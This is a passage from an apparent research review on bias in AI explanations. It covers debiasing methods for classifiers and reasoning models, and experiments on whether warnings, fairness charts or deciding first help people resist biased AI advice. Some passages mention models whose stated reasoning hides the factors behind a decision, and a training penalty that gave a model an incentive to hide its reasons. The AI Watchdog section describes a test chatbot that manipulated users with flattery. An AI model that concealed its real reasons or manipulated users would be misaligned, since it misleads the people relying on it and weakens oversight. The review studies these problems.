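Some of the gains are uncertain. The error rates for offensive identity words suggest that the test set had only 14 non-toxic tweets containing them, so the apparent improvement from 81.0% to 71.4% amounts to one or two tweets. Also, when versions of their models had similar F1 scores, the researchers chose the one with the fewest false positives on validation data. They don't describe doing this for the standard model.

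The resulting rationales weren't always useful to a reader. For three non-toxic tweets that the standard model had flagged, the new model selected the verbs "keeps", "blame" and "have". For tweets that were clearly harmless, it often selected nothing. Such rationales avoid biased words, but a moderator can learn very little from them about why a post is acceptable.

### Training on human-marked evidence

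A more direct approach is to show the model which words people consider good evidence. In 2026, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, presented a method called Supervised Rational Attention. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts in which annotators had marked the words that made a post offensive or hateful. The training cost is

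cost = classification error + α · average of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the share of attention the model gives to word i, and rᵢ is 1 if most annotators marked the word and 0 if they didn't. The second term applies only to offensive and hateful posts with marked evidence.

The table compares the method with standard BERT and with masked rationale prediction, another method that trains on human-marked words. The fairness scores measure how often a model ranks a toxic post above a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

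| Measure | Standard BERT | Supervised Rational Attention | Masked rationale prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.0% | 69.6% | 70.4% |
| Agreement with marked words (F1) | 0.497 | 0.651 | 0.504 |
| Fairness: both posts mention a group | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.815 |
| Fairness: only the normal post does | 0.709 | 0.718 | 0.748 |
| Fairness: only the toxic post does | 0.757 | 0.835 | 0.854 |

The rationales became much more plausible, but the fairness results were mixed. Supervised Rational Attention was better than standard BERT at recognising toxic posts about a group, but worse at telling toxic posts from normal ones when both mentioned a group.

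These comparisons may not show the effect of the human evidence, because the figures for the other models come from earlier work. When Eilertsen and colleagues varied only α in their own model, from 0 to 100, the first fairness score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, while a stricter measure of agreement with the marked words rose from 0.019 to 0.572. The supervision changed what the model highlighted but had almost no effect on that kind of fairness.

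One reason could be that the method trains only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that distribute attention between words. That head can learn to highlight the right words while the others still use identity terms. The highlighted words were also slightly less important to the prediction than those of standard BERT (comprehensiveness of 0.417 versus 0.447), so the more plausible rationales were not more faithful by this measure.

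Training a model on words that people marked as evidence may also fail to make its rationales equally plausible for different groups. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, tested this on HateXplain with RoBERTa. They trained it with human-marked words, with an adversary trained to detect which group a post is about, or with both. They measured the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the groups for which the model's highlights matched people's best and worst.

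| Training | Accuracy | Agreement with people | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With human evidence | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Human evidence mainly improved overall agreement, while the adversary mainly narrowed the gap. These differences need confirmation, since Talukdar and colleagues elsewhere report an accuracy of only 69.2% for the standard RoBERTa model. The scores for small groups, such as refugees, are also less certain.

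### Do fairer models give better reasons?

Brandl and colleagues found little sign that reducing a model's bias also makes its rationales more plausible, as it might if bias makes the model rely on poor evidence. They compared an ordinary model with five fairness methods and three kinds of extractive model on two tasks. One was predicting medical occupations from 10,000 BIOS biographies, 100 of which had human-marked evidence. The other used 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

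The table shows some of the results for biographies. The gender gap is the difference in F1 between men and women, in points. Agreement is the share of human-marked words that the model also ranked as most important.

| Model | Gender gap | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 52.0% |
| Fairness method that discourages overconfidence | 1.0 | 49.4% |
| Fairness method that neutralises gender words | 4.2 | 48.7% |
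| Standard extractive model | 1.7 | 45.7% |
| Best extractive model for agreement | 3.0 | 50.7% |

The fairest model had less plausible rationales than the ordinary one, and none of the extractive models agreed better with people. On the court cases, the extractive models agreed better, but the differences between applicants' claims against Eastern European and other states grew. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and plausibility are independent. With nine models and small gaps, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship between the two.

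Neutralising gender words left the widest gap, although it removed the most gender information. It was much more useful when the model was trained on an artificial, extremely biased version of the data, in which all nurses and psychologists were women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. Neutralisation then scored an F1 of 61.5 for male nurses, while the other fairness methods the researchers tested scored 0. Removing gendered words can therefore stop a model from relying on an extreme stereotype, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the smaller disparities in real data.

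### Does learning to explain make a model less biased?

Training models to write out their reasons might also improve their reasoning. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) used human-written rationales to train language models to give an answer and then a rationale. They compared these models with others trained only to answer.

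One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" are unusually common in contradictions. A model that relies on such words will fail on "hard" test questions, where those words point to the wrong answer.

Learning to explain helped most when there was little training data. On the hard questions, it raised the accuracy of BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, by 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 training examples but lowered it by 2.8 points with 100,000. On a second task, answering common-sense questions, the results were more mixed but again tended to be worse with more data.

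The content of the rationales mattered. With 1,000 examples, human rationales raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.0 points, but shuffling them so that each was paired with the wrong question lowered it by 2.5. On common-sense questions, rationales explaining why the correct answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while those explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7.

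Ross and colleagues tested models with at most 774 million parameters, and larger models within a family generally benefited more. Their models also answered before explaining, so a rationale couldn't influence the answer it accompanied. Current reasoning models usually reason before answering. The study did not test social bias, but it showed that a model can come to rely more on bad reasons after learning from good ones.

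### Choosing fairer reasoning in language models

Newer methods are designed to reduce bias in the step-by-step reasoning of language models. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to score each step for fairness. They first generated 255,000 reasoning steps for questions from BBQ, the test of social bias, and had GPT-4o-mini label each one as biased or unbiased. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of human annotators in 75% of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in 88%.

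To make a decision, a language model writes 32 separate lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The scoring model rates every step, and r is the average for one line. The answers then go to a weighted vote, with weights proportional to

w = exp(r / τ)

A lower value of τ gives fairer reasoning more influence. In one example about a criminal defendant, reasoning that cited the defendant's race scored 0.699, while reasoning that treated race as neutral scored 0.931. With τ = 0.2, the second counts about 3.2 times as much as the first.

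The method reduced the difference in false positives between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy. On a four-occupation version of BIOS, it narrowed gender gaps by more than 20%. It also worked with reasoning from a different family of language models, which were small by current standards, such as one with 3 billion parameters.

The scores can be wrong because they depend on what each step mentions, not on whether the step affects the answer. Hall and colleagues describe two lines of reasoning that both cited a racial stereotype. One relied mainly on other evidence and the other used the stereotype in its conclusion, but their scores were almost the same, at 0.7443 and 0.7450. A bias that never appears in the text is even harder to catch. If none of the 32 lines mentions race, as in Karvonen and Marks's résumé experiment, the scores may not show which ones race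 influenced.

The method uses the scores only to choose between lines of reasoning, not to train the language model. It therefore gives the model no incentive to hide its reasons, unlike the penalty in Google's accidental training run. Using the same scores as a training reward could recreate that problem.

*COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) instead intervenes while the model is writing. The method replaces sensitive words in the prompt with neutral ones, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the replacement, and then reduces the influence of the sensitive words. Across six models, this lowered standard measures of bias by 30% to 55%, while accuracy on reasoning tasks stayed about the same. But masking a name or pronoun doesn't remove proxies elsewhere in the text unless the developer also treats those as sensitive.

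Examples in the prompt can also reduce bias. *DR.GAP* (2025) gives models examples of gender-neutral reasoning and reports fewer reasoning steps that rely on stereotypes or on guesses based on gender. The share of harmless mentions of gender stayed the same, so the method did not simply suppress the topic.

Reinforcement learning may reduce or increase bias, depending on what it rewards. Kini and colleagues found that stereotyping increased most when reinforcement learning rewarded better reasoning. *BiasGRPO* (2026) uses a similar training algorithm but rewards less biased answers. Its qualitative examples concern the answers, so they don't show whether the reasons behind those answers became fairer or more faithful.

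### What developers must know in advance

Each method depends on information about the bias, the affected groups or good evidence. This limits where developers can use it.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Energy penalty (He and colleagues) | Gender labels for the training texts |
| User corrections (Majumder and colleagues) | A debiased model and users who can recognise bias |
| Invariant rationalization (Chuang and colleagues) | Environments in which the misleading correlation varies |
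| Supervised Rational Attention (Eilertsen and colleagues) | Words that people have marked as evidence |
| Human evidence with an adversary (Talukdar and colleagues) | Marked words and labels for the groups mentioned |
| Fairness scores for reasoning (Hall and colleagues) | Examples of biased and unbiased reasoning |
| Masking during writing (Fayyazi and colleagues) | The sensitive words in each prompt |

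Lenders and employers may not have gender or race labels, and privacy rules can make them hard to collect. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) proposes using the text people write about themselves in their profiles instead. That text could still help someone infer private traits.

Two of the fairness methods that Brandl and colleagues tested need no demographic information, because they only discourage overconfident predictions. One of them halved the gender gap in the biographies, from 2.0 to 1.0 points, but increased the gap between groups of states in the court cases from 0.2 to 2.9. Without group labels for at least some test cases, a developer could not tell whether the method had narrowed a gap or widened it.

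## What helps readers resist a biased rationale?

Warning people, or having them judge a case before they see the AI's answer, can reduce how often they follow its mistakes. However, the effects are inconsistent, and most of the experiments did not measure fairness. One parole experiment did measure it and reported fairer decisions, but the improvement may come from how the researchers measured fairness.

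### Showing readers how biased the model is

Daish and colleagues designed a chart, which they call a fairness explanation, that shows how far a model departs from a chosen standard of fairness. The chart describes the whole model, whereas an ordinary rationale explains one prediction. A red line shows how biased the model is and against which group, and bars show how much each feature contributes.

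The standard in this case was that refusals of parole should be equally reliable for Black and white candidates:

bias = share of refused white candidates who reoffend − share of refused Black candidates who reoffend

If 70% of the white candidates a model refuses go on to reoffend, but only 50% of the Black candidates it refuses do, a refusal is more likely to be wrong if the candidate is Black. The bias is the difference, 20 percentage points. To find how much a feature contributes to it, a developer can shuffle that feature's values between people and measure the bias again. If shuffling the number of earlier crimes lowers the bias to 14 points, that feature contributes 6 points.

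In the experiment, 48 Americans with no special expertise decided whether to grant parole. Each person judged 8 candidates without help, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart, and the order of the rounds varied. The researchers copied real criminal histories across both races and both sexes, so neither race nor sex predicted reoffending.

The experiment simulated its recommendations instead of using a real model. The recommendations were right half the time for every group, and a random number generator produced the charts, half of which showed high bias. The charts therefore couldn't help anyone identify a wrong recommendation, and the experiment didn't test whether people can resist biased recommendations.

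The table shows the main results. The gaps are averages of each participant's own gap, in percentage points.

| Measure | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Refused candidates who reoffended | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
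| Gap in refusal rates between Black and white candidates | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but refusals became more reliable, and this effect was large by the usual standards (η² = 0.21). Seven of the ten measures of unfairness also differed significantly between the rounds.

### Why the gaps may have shrunk

The researchers ignored the direction of each gap, so luck alone can produce one. An unbiased person who judges four Black and four white candidates might be right about three of one group and two of the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates in each group, luck matters less.

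A person who is right 60% of the time about both groups would still show an average accuracy gap of about 27 percentage points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. The reported accuracy gaps are no larger than these and shrink in much the same way. Daish and colleagues write that they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers. Even so, the results are weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

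The improvement in refusals is also doubtful. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time, more than half of the people they refused overall must have reoffended. The reported average share of 45.3% is hard to reconcile with this. It could be that low if the study counted participants who refused nobody as zero, which would happen most often in the round with only eight decisions.

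The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the charts and 56.6% with them (p = 0.305). They also rated the system less usable with the charts, at 65.2 out of 100 compared with 72.8 without them.

Daish and colleagues warn that the choice of fairness standard is likely to influence people's decisions. Suppose a model refuses parole to 50 of 100 people in one group, 40 of whom would reoffend, and to 20 of 100 people in another, 16 of whom would reoffend. Its refusals are right 80% of the time for both groups, so a chart comparing that rate would show no bias. But if 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would reoffend in total, the model wrongly refuses parole to 20% of those who would not reoffend in the first group and only 5% in the second. A reader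 who relied on the chart would have no reason to correct for this difference.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons, such as how similar the flavours were.

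Some participants saw the suggestion and reasons immediately. Others, in the forcing designs, had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

| Meals | No AI | AI with reasons | AI with reasons and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

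Cognitive forcing reduced how often people followed the AI's mistakes from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also makes people rely less on correct predictions, which may explain why it didn't improve accuracy across all meals.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%, compared with a non-significant rise from 3% to 6% for others. The researchers did not measure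 fairness towards any social group.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the commit-first procedure separately. They gave 150 people witness statements about three defendants and asked them to rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. For the third defendant, the AI's rating contradicted the evidence.

Of the 74 people who judged this case before seeing the AI's rating, 66.2% were right. After they saw the rating and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen the rating from the start. Only 10 of the 74 ended up agreeing with the AI, but its mistake made the group less certain of a judgement that most had got right, and 32 settled on "medium".

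A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. Among those who judged first, 31.3% were right about all three cases in which the AI erred, compared with 29.5% of the others. Agudo and colleagues cite a more favourable experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial risk, in which people who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first and use AI as a second opinion, with a third party settling disagreements.

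Committing to an answer first may also protect readers less over many cases. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before they saw the neural network's answer, yet their first answers gradually moved towards its bias.

Accuracy alone can't show whether such procedures make decisions fairer. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026) compared a design that gives recommendations with one built around hypotheses. Performance was identical, but recommendations made people accept weaker evidence, which changed the distribution of their errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. In hiring, a similar change could affect one group more than another without altering accuracy.

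### Do warnings work?

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute reused the invented disease from their earlier experiments. The AI again got one kind of tissue sample wrong every time and gave no reasons. In the first experiment, some participants learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples the AI got wrong.

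| Experiment | With AI, warned | With AI, not warned | Afterwards, warned | Afterwards, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Third (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The figures for the first experiment leave out a third group, who learned that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This is a more reassuring way of saying that 20% were wrong, and it did not significantly reduce errors.

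Warnings improved accuracy in the first two experiments, although in the first experiment the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The third experiment repeated the second with an added control group, and accuracy did not differ significantly between warned and unwarned people in either phase.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in their third experiment reduced the after-effect. Unwarned people later made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. Comparing warned and unwarned people directly is the better test, and it leaves the benefit uncertain.

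A warning about bias can also be misplaced. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with one.

Warnings may work better if they appear when people need them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested this with 150 people who made choices while talking to a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery. The table shows how often they followed its manipulative recommendations.

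| Help given | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning during the conversation | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning during the conversation had a significant effect. Making people write a reply had no detectable benefit, and the study cites earlier research in which cognitive forcing also did not help against a biased AI. The effect of the briefings, a short form of training, narrowly missed significance.

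The successful warning changed people's choices without making them better at recognising manipulation. Across all five groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. This suggests that readers can sometimes resist a bias without identifying it. However, the chatbot's tactics were not social biases, and the experiment measured compliance rather than fairness.

### Showing what would change the prediction

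Unlike a general warning, a counterfactual explanation might let readers identify which recommendations to reject, because it shows what would have to be different for the model to change its prediction. In the loan experiment, for example, it might have shown that an applicant would have received a favourable prediction if she had attended a coeducational college, which would reveal the effect of a proxy in her case.

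*Improving understanding and trust in AI* examines how counterfactual explanations affect users' understanding and trust. Neither outcome shows whether people make fairer decisions, and greater trust would be harmful if the model were biased. To test whether counterfactuals help, researchers could add them to biased recommendations and record which recommendations people override.

### Would a duty to give reasons reduce bias?

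The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names.

Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. But an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

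The experiments offer little evidence that a duty to give reasons will by itself make decisions fairer. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's reasons still followed most of its mistakes. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not be enough either, since a general warning helped in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments but had no clear effect when they repeated it.

Overseers who can disagree with an algorithm may also rarely do so. Agudo and colleagues cite figures from Catalonia, where officials reportedly disagreed with an algorithm's assessments of prisoners only 3.2% of the time, even though only about 18% of the prisoners it classified as high-risk went on to reoffend.

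The right to an explanation could still reduce bias in a way these experiments did not test. The right belongs to the person affected by a decision, while the readers in the experiments made the decisions. A rejected applicant has a stronger motive to look for a bad reason, and might use the explanation to challenge the decision. A lender that expects such challenges might also correct its model in advance.
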